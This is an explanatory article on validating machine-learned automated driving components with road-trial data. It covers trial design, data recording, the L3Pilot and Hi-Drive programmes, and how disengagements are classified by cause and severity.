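# Validating learned automated driving components with road trial data

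## Learned driving components and what a road trial can test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, within stated conditions, without a driver supervising it. Robotaxis use such systems, and so do a few private cars on motorways. Much of the software consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a program that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can specify in advance everything such a program should do, so developers and regulators judge it partly through road trials, in which they record what happens on public roads and use the record to support a claim about safety. Even after a million kilometres, a trial may not show which part of the software made an error, or whether a driver who took over prevented a crash.

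### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. In the conventional, modular design, a chain of separate programs connects the car's sensors to its brakes. Cameras record her outline and colour, lidar (laser ranging) measures her distance, and radar measures her distance and speed. Detection software finds her in these data, draws a box around her and labels it "pedestrian". Tracking software links the boxes from successive moments into a single object with a speed and a direction.

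Perception software produces an object list, with one entry for each road user nearby. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this list as the interface between perception and the software that follows it. Prediction software then estimates where each road user will be over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a path and speed that keep clear of them, and control software turns the plan into commands such as brake pressure.

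Hoss and colleagues sort the errors in an object list by type. For example, a pedestrian may be missing from the list, listed with too low a speed, or labelled "cyclist". The later programs use the list as it stands, so an early error carries through to them. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts this among the main drawbacks of modular designs and adds that a box and a label leave out the surrounding scene, which the planner might have needed.

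Late detection alone can cause a collision. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the distance is 4.2 + 5.8 = 10.0 metres, so the car stops just short of a pedestrian who is just over 10 metres ahead. If the tracker takes another half second to confirm that she is there, the car covers 8.3 metres before it starts to slow and hits her at about 25 km/h, although the planning and braking code contains no fault. A perception failure is an error large or lasting enough to affect safe driving in this way, so a bounding box that flickers for a twentieth of a second usually doesn't count.

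Learned components are most firmly established in detection and classification, but they have spread to other stages of the driving system. Both sensing and decision-making now usually rely on machine learning, as Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues observe in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the record of a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and researchers.

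### When there is no object list

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 road-following system whose network had 29 units in its middle layer. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the approach's commercial turning point to 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software and replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

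Developers train such a network as a whole, using the error in the final driving output to adjust every layer, including those that process the raw images. The intermediate layers therefore learn whatever internal quantities improve the driving, and none of these has to correspond to "pedestrian, ten metres, walking". If the car brakes late for a pedestrian, a tester cannot look up whether the network failed to register her, misjudged her path or gave her too little weight. The older, modular design lets a tester pinpoint the faulty module, which *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names as its main advantage.

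Without an object list, a road trial loses a point at which testers can measure perception. They can compare each entry in such a list with ground truth, the best available record of what was really there. Hoss and colleagues cite a testing framework from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which recommends looking at perception outputs because they show at what range the software detected an obstacle and whether it got the class, position and size right. The car's path alone doesn't show any of this directly, since a car can miss a pedestrian and still pass her safely because it happened to be turning onto another road.

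Several current designs lie between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a model trained end to end that also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. A separate onboard program checks every path the model proposes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise proposes combining end-to-end learning with interpretable interfaces between modules. Waymo has a commercial reason to favour the mixed design, and its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticised competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But the academic reviews also describe the difficulty of tracing errors in a pure end-to-end model.

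An object list from a mixed design is weaker evidence of what influenced the planned path than one from a modular system. The parts of Waymo's model also exchange embeddings, long strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A pedestrian who is correctly listed may therefore have had no effect on the planned path, and one who is missing from the list may still have affected it. Testers have to check the list and the driving separately.

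### Why a learned component is hard to validate

Verification checks whether a component meets its specification. Validation checks whether the vehicle is safe enough in real use, including whether the specification itself was right. *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Czarnecki, gives a sample requirement for a pedestrian detector. It must detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position error of at most half a metre and a probability of a miss of one in a billion or less. By the sum above, 10 metres is just about enough to stop at 30 km/h, but the same car needs 23 metres at 50 km/h. A detector could therefore pass verification and still detect pedestrians too late for the car to stop on an ordinary city street.

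Even this requirement is far from complete. It leaves unclear whether a person pushing a bicycle, someone on a skateboard or a child half hidden by a parked van counts as a pedestrian. It also gives no unit for the one in a billion, which could be per image, per pedestrian or per hour. An engineer can close some of these gaps, but the central one remains because no one has a rule that separates all images containing a pedestrian from all images without one. If such a rule existed, there would be no need to train a detector. Hoss and colleagues apply this point to ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. The standard presupposes a full specification, but perception software has none beyond its training set, so they conclude that testers can never verify the software completely.

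Training examples take the place of the missing specification, so their gaps and mistakes carry over to the learned component. Czarnecki lists several ways this happens. Labelers disagree about where a box should end or whether a person is walking or riding, and settling a label may take as many as six independent votes. On the road, the component then encounters things the examples did not contain, such as a new shape of car, an unfamiliar posture, insects on the lidar or a misaligned camera. The software can also learn the wrong thing from good examples. In one image on Czarnecki's slides, an explanation method showed that a tree in the background had contributed to the classification "car". A network that relies on such background cues may score well on test images from the same streets as the training images and do worse elsewhere.

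Retraining a network to correct one behaviour may also change others, a problem that is much milder in conventional software. A programmer who corrects a rule about traffic cones can usually trace which other code depends on it. A network stores what it has learned about cones, pedestrians and wet asphalt in the same numerical weights, and training on new pictures of cones changes many of those weights at once. The unintended changes in behaviour are mostly small, but not all are improvements.

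Retraining is also routine. Waymo describes an ongoing cycle in which software flags poor driving on the road, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the company tests the new model in simulation before release. It then distils the large model by training a smaller network to imitate it, and the smaller network runs in the car. Strictly speaking, the kilometres driven are therefore evidence only for the version that drove them, and only for the small network on board. The developer has to justify how much of that evidence carries over to the next version.

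A flawless detector would not necessarily make the vehicle safe. Troubitsyna and colleagues call a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, because safety belongs to the whole system. A late detection may be harmless at walking pace but fatal at 50 km/h, unless a second sensor, a cautious planner or an attentive human compensates for it.

### Who watches the road

The level of automation determines how much depends on that human. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, defines the common scale. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver monitors the road throughout, even when software is steering and braking. At Level 3, the ADS monitors the road, but the person in the driver's seat must be ready to resume driving when the system signals. At Level 4, the ADS must also be able to reach a safe state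 without anyone's help, within limited conditions. Level 5 has no such limits on conditions.

A system's automation level describes the roles its designer assigned, not how well it drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised end-to-end products that can drive a whole city trip while the driver keeps watch. These products are still Level 2, and both the software and the driver contribute to a clean record.

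A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. An ODD might consist of motorways in slow traffic, in fair weather, with clear lane markings. Its boundaries are less clear on the road. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. The system may continue for a while by following a map and the car in front. If the lines stay missing, it issues a takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume driving (the term in J3016 is "request to intervene"). A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. Takeover time is the time from the request until the driver has deactivated the automation.

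If nobody takes over, the system may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a safe state, usually a stop. J3016 defines only the end state, the "minimal risk condition", and does not guarantee that a Level 3 system can always reach it unaided. The terminology is still changing. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would add "mitigated risk condition" to one table of the draft United Nations regulation.

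A disengagement is an unplanned end of automated driving in which a test driver or remote operator takes control. It may follow a takeover request, or the driver may act unprompted. In everyday use, "disengage" has a broader meaning, and SAE International also uses it for switching the system off at the end of a shift. Comparing counts from two companies therefore requires knowing what each company counted.

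A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world, such as smoke or an unusual lane closure, that exposes a weakness in the system. Whether a circumstance qualifies therefore depends on the system. Low sun may blind one camera but leave a car with lidar unaffected, so a list of triggering conditions drawn up for one vehicle needs checking before it is applied to another.

### What the kinds of road evidence can show

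United Nations rules on automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026). Simulation can cover situations too dangerous to stage on a street. Hoss and colleagues still consider real-world tests pivotal for perception, because simulators poorly reproduce how sensors interact with rain, glare and reflective surfaces.

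"Road trial" covers quite different arrangements, and the person who can step in largely determines what a trial can measure.

| Arrangement | Who drives | What testers can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | The ADS, with a trained driver ready to take over | Perception output, driving behaviour, disengagements | What would have followed without the takeover; how customers would react |
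| Pilot with ordinary drivers | The system, with a member of the public at the wheel | Everyday use and misuse, responses to takeover requests | Many perception errors, unless the cars carry extra reference sensors |
| Staged automation | A hidden human, while the participant believes the car drives itself | Attention, trust and takeover time, at moments the researcher chooses | Everything about the real system's perception |
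| Shadow mode | A human, while the software computes silently and controls nothing | Perception errors, disagreements between software and driver | The consequences of the software's own choices |
| Driverless service | The ADS, sometimes with advice from remote staff | Crashes, minimal risk manoeuvres, how other road users respond | Driver takeovers |

Safety drivers protect the public, but when they intervene, the trial can't show what the car would have done. If a driver brakes while a pedestrian is still 12 metres away, nobody learns whether the car would have braked a moment later. Developers can replay the scene in simulation to find out, but in a plain replay the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replay insufficient for this reason and argues for simulated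 traffic that reacts. The answer then depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrian behaves.

Shadow mode, in which the software runs while a human drives, has a similar gap. The software might have changed lane where the human did not, and from then on the recording shows a journey the software would not have made. Its perception output is still usable, because whether a pedestrian is in the camera image does not depend on who is driving, but the run is much weaker evidence about planning. Developers can also use fleet recordings both to train a model and to evaluate its successor, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe both uses. Unless the developer keeps the training and evaluation recordings separate, the new model will look better than it is.

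Staged automation, often called a Wizard of Oz study, does not use the driving software, but it gives researchers control over the test conditions. A researcher who wants to know how quickly people respond to a takeover request while reading can issue the same request to fifty participants at the same bend. A pilot with ordinary drivers might take months to produce fifty comparable events, though its drivers would be using the actual product, with whatever habits they had formed.

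Waymo argues that no amount of supervised driving can replace driverless operation, because human supervisors may smooth over awkward situations without noticing. The company runs the largest driverless service and benefits from this argument, but the mechanism is plausible, and the table's first row gives an example of it. Driverless service also provides data on crashes, the outcome that matters most. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports more than 170 million driverless miles by December 2025, with 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities, depending on crash severity. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the vehicle and its operation as a whole rather than the detector alone.

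The label "driverless" also needs checking. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that when Tesla opened its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, a safety driver sat in the passenger seat and remote operators could potentially intervene. Those miles belong in the first row of the table. Miles with nobody on hand to take over accumulate only after someone has decided to let the car drive alone, so the evidence for that first decision has to come from the other rows, from simulation and from the test track.

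## Designing the trial and recording its data

Before the first car sets off, testers make most of the decisions that limit what a road trial can prove. They state the claim being tested, list the conditions, choose routes and times, and decide how much driving each condition needs. They also pick a human baseline, fix the software version, brief the safety drivers and set up the recording. If they make a mistake in one of these steps, driving more kilometres rarely corrects it.

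Two European research programmes ran into many of these problems. L3Pilot tested prototype Level 3 systems at 14 sites in seven countries. According to Andreone (2021), the tests ran from April 2019 to February 2021. Volkswagen coordinated the 34 partners, 13 of them carmakers. The successor programme, Hi-Drive, which ended in 2025, tried to extend the conditions in which such cars can keep driving themselves.

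### The claim and its conditions

"The system is safe on motorways" is too vague to test, because almost no result would clearly contradict it. A testable claim names a behaviour, the conditions and the result that would count as failure. L3Pilot's motorway systems drove at up to 130 km/h (Weber, Hiller and colleagues, 2022, *Open Data Supplementing Information*). At that speed, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 127 metres to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs about 181 metres. A testable claim might therefore be that a named software version detects a stationary vehicle in its lane at 130 metres or more on dry roads and 185 metres or more on wet ones, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.

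Testers should write down the claim they are testing before they drive, or they can later pick whichever claim the results support. Connected Automated Driving's *Test study design and operations execution documentation*, a European checklist, covers the purpose, research questions, recruitment, equipment, test site, dates and test plan.

The trial's conditions come from the operational design domain (ODD). Before Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in 2022, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International described its ODD as motorways at up to 60 km/h with at least two lanes each way and detectable lane markings, excluding tunnels, toll booths, heavy rain, ice and heavy fog. For a trial, "heavy rain" needs a threshold in millimetres per hour and an instrument to measure it. Without them, a developer can decide after a failure in moderate rain that the rain was heavy, and exclude the failure from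 the results as outside the ODD.

A trial needs drives planned to reach the edge of the ODD, because a Level 3 system must recognise when it is about to leave the ODD. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, a simulator study within L3Pilot, the system issued takeover requests at motorway entries and exits, at construction sites, in heavy rain and where lane markings were missing. A road trial of a similar system would need to cover all of these situations.

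L3Pilot's common database excluded driving outside the operational design domain (ODD). Weber and colleagues report that the sites delivered 2,267 hours of motorway data, of which 1,808 reached the database. The other fifth either lay outside the ODD or had quality problems. Excluding out-of-ODD driving makes sense for a comparison of normal driving, but it also removes data on what happens when a vehicle reaches the end of its ODD.

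### Routes, times and exposure

Developers may choose easy routes because they have already mapped them, the depot is nearby and the safety drivers know the awkward junctions. If the team also tuned the software on those routes, the trial measures performance on familiar roads and provides little evidence about the rest of the ODD. One remedy is to list every road section in the ODD and draw the test routes from that list at random. If some sections are too dangerous or impractical, the team should record which ones it rejected and why. Results still have limits even when routes are chosen carefully. Innamaa, Merat and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological challenges related to real-world automated driving pilots*, warn that each result may hold only for certain routes, speeds and weather.

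Daily scheduling often biases a trial towards dry weather. Cancelling a drive because of a storm warning may be the right decision, but if replacement drives take place on the next dry day, after a few months the trial will include far less rain than ordinary driving does. Testers can limit this bias by fixing drive times in advance, logging every cancellation and moving cancelled wet drives to the next wet day.

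Exposure is how much of a given condition the cars meet, and each condition needs its own target. Kilometres suit ordinary motorway driving and hours suit darkness, but roadworks are better counted as encounters. Suppose rain falls during 8 per cent of driving hours and a quarter of the hours are dark. If the two are independent, 400 hours of driving contain only 8 hours of rain in the dark. If managers cancel half the wet drives, 4 hours remain, which readers can't tell from a total of "400 hours in all conditions". The size of each target depends on the failure rate being claimed.

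L3Pilot had this difficulty with traffic jams. Most of the driving took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier, and Weber and colleagues report that jams were hard to find. After filtering, the database held 1,976 jam episodes with automation and only 390 with a human driving. *Exploiting Big Data for Experiment Reporting* (Capello, Fresta, Bellotti and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hi-Drive reporting system with fields for the number of baseline runs, the tests at each time of day and the distance covered with automation active. A team that tracks these figures during the trial can correct a shortfall before the driving ends.

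Repeated laps inflate measured exposure. If a car passes the same four roadworks on each of 50 laps, it records 200 encounters but only four layouts. Later laps add some information because the light and traffic change, and repetition helps testers compare automated and manual driving at the same place. However, they show very little about how the detector would perform on a fifth layout. If developers also train the network on recordings from the early laps, the later laps test it on streets it was trained on. Reports should therefore give the number of distinct places, days and drivers as well as the kilometres driven.

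### A baseline for comparison

A count of hard braking or near misses means little unless testers know how often human drivers produce the same events on the same roads. L3Pilot collected this baseline by having people drive the test cars manually for about half of its 400,000 motorway kilometres. The remaining 200,000 or so were automated.

An unmatched human baseline can show a difference in performance where none exists. Suppose that both the system and human drivers brake hard twice per 1,000 km on dry roads and ten times per 1,000 km on wet roads. If 90 per cent of the automated distance is dry, the system's overall rate is 2.8 per 1,000 km. If only 60 per cent of the human distance is dry, the human rate is 5.2, and the system looks almost twice as good even though the two rates are the same on each surface. Matching by road, weather, light and traffic removes this effect, provided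 the testers recorded those conditions for both kinds of driving.

L3Pilot matched automated with manual driving mainly by driving situation. Analysts compared the two separately for each scenario and measure, such as acceleration or the time gap to the car ahead (Metz, 2021). They used Mann-Whitney U tests, which check whether values tend to be higher in one group than in the other.

Episodes of free driving could last from a few seconds to more than an hour, so the analysts cut them into ten-second pieces, along with episodes of following another car. This kept a brief episode from counting as much as a long one, but it also turned an hour on an empty motorway into 360 observations from one car, one driver and one road. The standard test wrongly treats these observations as independent, so it can overstate the certainty of its result. Resampling whole drives or whole drivers would give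 a more realistic margin of error.

The baseline also depends on who is driving. Of the 481 people in L3Pilot's motorway tests, 143 were professional or safety drivers, who may drive more smoothly than the public. Measuring the effect of one addition to the software requires comparing the automated system with and without it, not just with manual driving. Hi-Drive's slides in *Impacts of automated driving* (2026) therefore distinguish four conditions: manual driving without assistance, manual driving with it, the basic automated system, and the automated system with added technology and a wider ODD.

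### Fixed software and briefed drivers

Testers should freeze the software for the whole trial, including the network weights, the map and the sensor calibration. Engineers who find a fault during the trial will want to correct it, and must if it is dangerous, but the correction starts a new trial. If a team drives 20,000 km on each of three versions, only the last 20,000 km are direct evidence about the final one. Merging the three totals is especially misleading when the team has retrained the network on failures from the trial, because the combined data then include errors the network no longer makes, while new ones have had little time to appear.

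Safety drivers need written rules for taking over. If they are told only to intervene when uncomfortable, the number of takeovers partly reflects how nervous they are. Better rules require a takeover in specific situations, such as when the car crosses a lane line or fails to slow by a set distance from an obstacle, and whenever the driver is in doubt. Testers can't ask drivers to wait and see whether the car would crash. Experienced drivers also learn where the system struggles and take over just before that point, so the data may show no perception failures at the worst junction on the route. Testers should therefore rotate drivers between routes. Drivers should state the reason for each takeover aloud immediately, while the recorder is running.

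L3Pilot fitted some cars with driving-school pedals so that a trained observer in the passenger seat could brake. Innamaa and colleagues note that the presence of a safety driver may change how an ordinary driver behaves. They contrast such pilot studies with field operational tests, in which members of the public use a nearly finished product in daily life for weeks, usually with no experimenter on board. The prototypes were too immature for such tests. In L3Pilot's city tests, only 17 professionals drove, and 160 other participants rode as passengers.

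### What to record

Suppose a car on a motorway brakes late for a stopped van and the safety driver takes over. To find out why the car braked late, investigators need several records from the same few seconds.

| Record | What it shows about the van |
|---|---|
| Raw camera, lidar and radar data | Whether the sensors could register the van, and from what distance |
| Object list and tracks | When perception software first listed the van, and with what position, speed and label |
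| Predictions, planned path and brake commands | Whether the planner had the van in time and still reacted late |
| Car's motion, pedal and steering inputs | Whether the software or the driver braked first |
| Driver video and takeover requests | Where the driver was looking, and whether a warning came |
| Versions of software, map and calibration | Which network made the error, so that engineers can rerun it |

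If the images show the van clearly at 200 metres but the object list includes it only from 90 metres, the delay lies in perception. If the list includes it from 180 metres, investigators should look at prediction and planning. Without the raw data, investigators can't tell whether the system missed the van or a lorry was hiding it. For an end-to-end model without an object list, engineers must rerun the exact network on the raw data, perhaps with the van edited out, to see whether the van influenced the path.

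The records also need a common clock. At 130 km/h a car covers 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second, so a camera clock that runs a tenth of a second late puts a van 3.6 metres away from its lidar position. An investigator could mistake this for a perception error. L3Pilot's *Guidelines and Lessons Learned* (2021) has separate sections on time synchronisation, reference data and software versions.

Storage is the main reason teams don't keep all their data. One uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 images a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour, and a test car may have eight or more. Many recorders therefore hold the last half minute or so in a temporary buffer and save it only after a trigger, such as hard braking, a takeover request or the driver touching the wheel.

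Event-triggered recording works for failures that disturb the drive. But if the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, the miss triggers neither braking nor a warning. If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car passes normally and the recorder overwrites the only evidence of a failure that might kill someone at the next crossing. In tests described in 2024, the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA staged a more visible "silent error", in which a car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane with no warning on the display. A recorder triggered by system warnings would save nothing in that case, and one triggered by the driver taking the wheel would depend on the driver noticing the drift.

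Trigger files can't supply a rate of perception errors because they leave out most of the errors the system did not detect. Testers can reduce the gap by recording the small files (object lists, commands, versions) continuously and saving raw data at random moments. Random samples give a fair estimate of common errors but capture few rare ones. If a brief error occurs once in ten hours and the recorder keeps one random minute in each hour, the team captures about one example per 600 hours. For rare errors, a trial needs to record all raw data on at least some cars, or use a separate reference sensor that triggers the recorder whenever its detections differ from the object list.

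### Pooling data from rival carmakers

L3Pilot's carmakers agreed to share results only if nobody could use them to rank the cars or reverse-engineer the software. Each site converted its recordings to a common format and passed them to one or two research partners, who reduced them to summary values such as mean speed or maximum braking in each scenario. Only these summaries, without the site's name, went into the shared database. The researchers who analyzed the database could therefore compare thousands of episodes but could not reconstruct a failure in any of them.

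Confidentiality required removing more than names from the data. Weber and colleagues report that in over 40 per cent of observations the speed limit was hidden, because it could have identified a site, or there was no limit, as on some German motorways. The analysts shifted the speeds within each speed-limit group so that every group had the same midpoint. They could then test whether automated cars drove faster or slower than manual ones, but not by what percentage. The open dataset omits lane changes in cities because not all three city sites had performed them, so publishing them would have revealed whose data they were.

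One of the city sites also had far more driving data than the other two. To stop it from dominating the results, the analysts drew 50 balanced samples, taking fewer episodes from the large site, and added a little random noise to disguise repeats. The balancing is sensible, but anyone who downloads the 50 samples and treats them as one large dataset counts the same driving many times.

Even a well-balanced average may not describe any of the systems tested. If one system needs ten takeovers per 1,000 km and two others need one each, the average is four. Innamaa and colleagues present the averaged effect as the aim because it indicates what to expect if such systems come into general use. That is a reasonable goal for transport policy, but an authority deciding whether to approve the first system would need the figures for that system alone.

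Hi-Drive pooled more varied material. *Hi-Drive Final Event* (2025), from ika, the automotive institute at RWTH Aachen University, reports that 20 teams with 37 prototype vehicles carried out 45 experiments, which the programme called operations, on public roads and test tracks. They made over 6,000 test runs across 38 use cases, and analysts pooled the operations into 17 clusters of similar use cases, with an average of fewer than three operations per cluster. The evaluation plan from Hi-Drive (2023) again used a common data format, but it provided for time series from selected scenarios as well as summary values, so analysts could follow how an episode developed. With so few operations in a cluster, though, one unusual car or test site can shift the result considerably, and readers can't see this from the cluster average.

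### ODD limits and takeover requests

L3Pilot's main finding here was that the prototypes reached the limits of their ODDs too often. CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, describes "fragmented availability" in *Addressing challenges toward the deployment of higher automation*: on a single trip a car ran into several ODD limits, and automation was available only between them. Hi-Drive (2025) called the repeated return to manual driving unacceptable for a marketable vehicle. CORDIS's summary of L3Pilot, *Piloting Automated Driving on European Roads*, calls the results "somewhat inconclusive" and points to immature systems with limited ODDs. CORDIS expects small benefits if cars can drive themselves only in good weather and simple traffic.

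The driving data in L3Pilot's open dataset cover speed, acceleration, lane position and following distance. They do not include a count of takeover requests, so they cannot show how often these occurred. Chalmers University of Technology reports that researchers studied how drivers responded to the requests, but this does not establish their frequency either.

Hi-Drive aimed to reduce takeover requests by adding what it called enablers, such as radio links between vehicles, more precise positioning and machine learning. CORDIS's *Developing robust self-driving vehicles that can go the distance* gives two examples. One car drove through an eight-kilometre German tunnel despite radar interference and the loss of GPS, and in Finland cars drove in bad weather at up to 50 km/h by using artificial landmarks instead of lane markings. These examples are good evidence that automation can work in such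 places, but they don't establish how reliably it works there or how well it would work in other tunnels.

According to ika, the enablers "significantly defragment ODDs", but its announcement gives no count of takeover requests with or without them. By mid-2024, Hi-Drive's teams had covered 20,000 km in 2,379 runs, or about 8.4 km per run, and the programme deliberately sought out demanding conditions. A rate of requests per 1,000 km from these runs would therefore be far from what a commuter experiences. To measure a commuter's rate, the same cars would have to make ordinary door-to-door trips with the enablers switched on and off, and testers would have to count every request.

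## Classifying disengagements

When a safety driver takes control, the car's log records the time and place, but not whether the car was about to hit something, was stuck behind a parked van, or was driving properly when the driver lost confidence in it. Before testers count the event for or against the system, they have to reconstruct the scene, estimate what the car would have done without the intervention, and assign a cause and a severity. A second reviewer should check these judgements.

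A small field test by the Technical University of Munich shows how disengagements can be classified and where this becomes difficult. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger et al., 2026) describes a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving program. Every ride had a safety driver, a software operator and a remote operator who could also take control. Over four days in September 2025, the van covered 236 km in 26 rides on one suburban route, with 30 disengagements.

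### Reconstructing and replaying the scene

In one event, the van's perception software lost track of a bus ahead, and the planner accelerated the van into the space that the bus still occupied. The team could reconstruct this sequence because it had recorded the main inputs and outputs of each module.

The next step is to estimate what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Suppose a car approaches a stationary bus at 50 km/h and its software loses track of the bus. The safety driver brakes at 6 m/s² when the bus is 37 metres away. The perception software keeps running after the takeover and finds the bus again 1.2 seconds later. If the car had continued at 50 km/h, it would have been 20.3 metres from the bus by then, too close to stop, since it needs 23 metres from that speed with a half-second delay. A reviewer might wrongly conclude that the software would have stopped in time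 by using the recorded distance of 24.7 metres, which is longer because the driver had been braking.

That conclusion assumes the software would have found the bus again at the same distance. If it had instead found the bus after the same amount of time, then without the driver's braking the car would have been only 20.3 metres away and would have hit the bus at about 20 km/h. The recording doesn't show which assumption is right, because it contains no sensor data from a car that kept its speed.

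Engineers can get closer to an answer by simulating the images that such a car would have received and running the same network on them. They should repeat the simulation with different detection delays, braking rates and reactions from other road users, and report the share of runs that end in a collision. A single replay gives only a yes or no, without showing how much the result depends on the assumptions. The Munich paper reports no simulated replay, and its annotator judged from the logs whether the van would have recovered.

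### Assigning a cause

The annotator traced each of the 30 events to one root cause. Twelve began in perception, eight in planning, three in hardware and one in localisation, which estimates the van's own position. The annotator attributed the other six to an over-cautious safety driver.

In eight of the perception events, the software lost an object it had already detected. In three of the other four, it read a red traffic light as green or off, and in the fourth it missed a green light. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7 per cent) without a disengagement. But four errors in 236 km amount to one every 59 km, or about 250 a year for a car that covers 15,000 km on similar roads.

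Six of the planning events happened near the end of the route, where stationary vehicles blocked the lane. The planner couldn't reliably distinguish a parked car from one queuing at a traffic light, so the van waited behind it. The other two involved hidden traffic. In one, the van was turning left across the oncoming lane while a bus hid an approaching car. The annotator judged that the perception software had performed as well as it could with a blocked view, and attributed the event to the planner because it didn't allow for hidden cars.

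Another reviewer might reasonably have recorded a late detection and blamed perception. A third might have blamed the team's software configuration. The team had switched off two Autoware modules relevant to such situations because one dealt only with hidden pedestrians and the other wasn't good enough.

Reviewers can prevent many of these disagreements with a written rule, such as assigning each event to the first module whose output was wrong given its input. Under this rule, the lost bus is a perception failure and the hidden car is a planning failure. However, the rule depends on boundaries between modules, so for a pure end-to-end model reviewers can often record only the driving error and the circumstances.

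### Assigning a severity

Standard measures of danger, such as the time left before a collision, don't apply to a van that has stopped safely and can't continue. Seegert and colleagues therefore sorted the events into five classes.

| Class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | A collision, road departure or other serious hazard was imminent | The link between software and vehicle failed during steering, and the van nearly hit the road boundary |
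| Precautionary | The system misbehaved briefly but would probably have recovered | Invented example: the software loses a car ahead, then finds it in time to brake |
| Regulatory violation | The car was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate physical danger | The software read a red light as green |
| Operational deadlock | The car stopped safely but could not find a way to continue | The van was stuck behind parked vehicles |
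| False positive intervention | The system was driving safely and legally | The driver took over as the van approached an object it had already detected |

The regulatory class is weak because it depends on circumstances that the software has no influence on. A misread red light that endangers no one would be critical if a pedestrian happened to be on the crossing. Reviewers can therefore record two severities, one for the scene as it was and one for the worst outcome that the same error could plausibly cause at that place. A deadlock also deserves two ratings, since a van that stops safely on a suburban street might stop on a railway crossing the next day.

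The distinction between the precautionary and false positive classes matters most to a developer, because only the precautionary class involves a software error. It also requires the most judgement from a reviewer. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their severity labels are subjective, and they had only one expert annotator. They suggest adding numerical measures for events involving a possible collision and asking drivers for a short comment at the time. Their annotator worked only from recorded data, which avoided influence from the drivers' explanations but also left out what the drivers had noticed. A reviewer can get both benefits by assigning a provisional label from the data before listening to the driver's comment.

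### Checking with a second reviewer

A second reviewer should label the same events without seeing the first reviewer's answers. Suppose two reviewers each label six of 30 interventions unnecessary, and three of those labels fall on the same events. They agree that 21 other interventions were necessary, so they agree on 24 of 30 events, or 80 per cent. Two people who each assigned six "unnecessary" labels at random would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 per cent of events on average, which is only 12 percentage points lower.

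Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a value that low, the team should rewrite its definitions and label the events again. A third person can then decide the remaining disputes. The report should give the original level of agreement as well as the final labels.

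### How classification changes the rate

The Munich team's headline rate is 30 disengagements in 236 km, or 0.127 per km (one every 7.9 km). Without the six unnecessary interventions, the rate is 0.102 per km (one every 9.8 km). Eight of the remaining 24 disengagements appear, from the paper's descriptions, to be deadlocks: the six blocked lanes, the missed green light and a hardware failure while the van stood at a traffic light. If a developer also excludes these, 16 disengagements remain, or 0.068 per km (one every 14.8 km).

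All three rates describe the same driving, but a developer who publishes only one can make the system look almost twice as good or as bad, so a trial report needs to give the count in each class. Disagreement between reviewers also affects the rate. If the two hypothetical reviewers above had labelled the Munich events, the rate would be 0.114 per km after removing only the three interventions both considered unnecessary, and 0.089 per km after removing all nine that at least one of them considered unnecessary.

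Subtracting unnecessary interventions also calls for caution because removing the event while keeping the kilometres treats the interrupted manoeuvre as a success, although nobody saw the van complete it. Five of the six unnecessary interventions came as the van approached detected objects, a situation in which the software sometimes lost them. A careful report would list the outcome of these five approaches as unknown.

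The route also limits how widely the result applies. The van repeatedly drove the same 9.9 km, between about 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The six blocked lanes, a fifth of the disengagements, all occurred on the final segment. On a route without badly parked cars, planning might have accounted for two events instead of eight. Even if the route were typical, thirty events would leave a wide margin of error. The study is useful for finding faults in this version of the software, but its disengagement rate is weak evidence of how the van would perform in another town.

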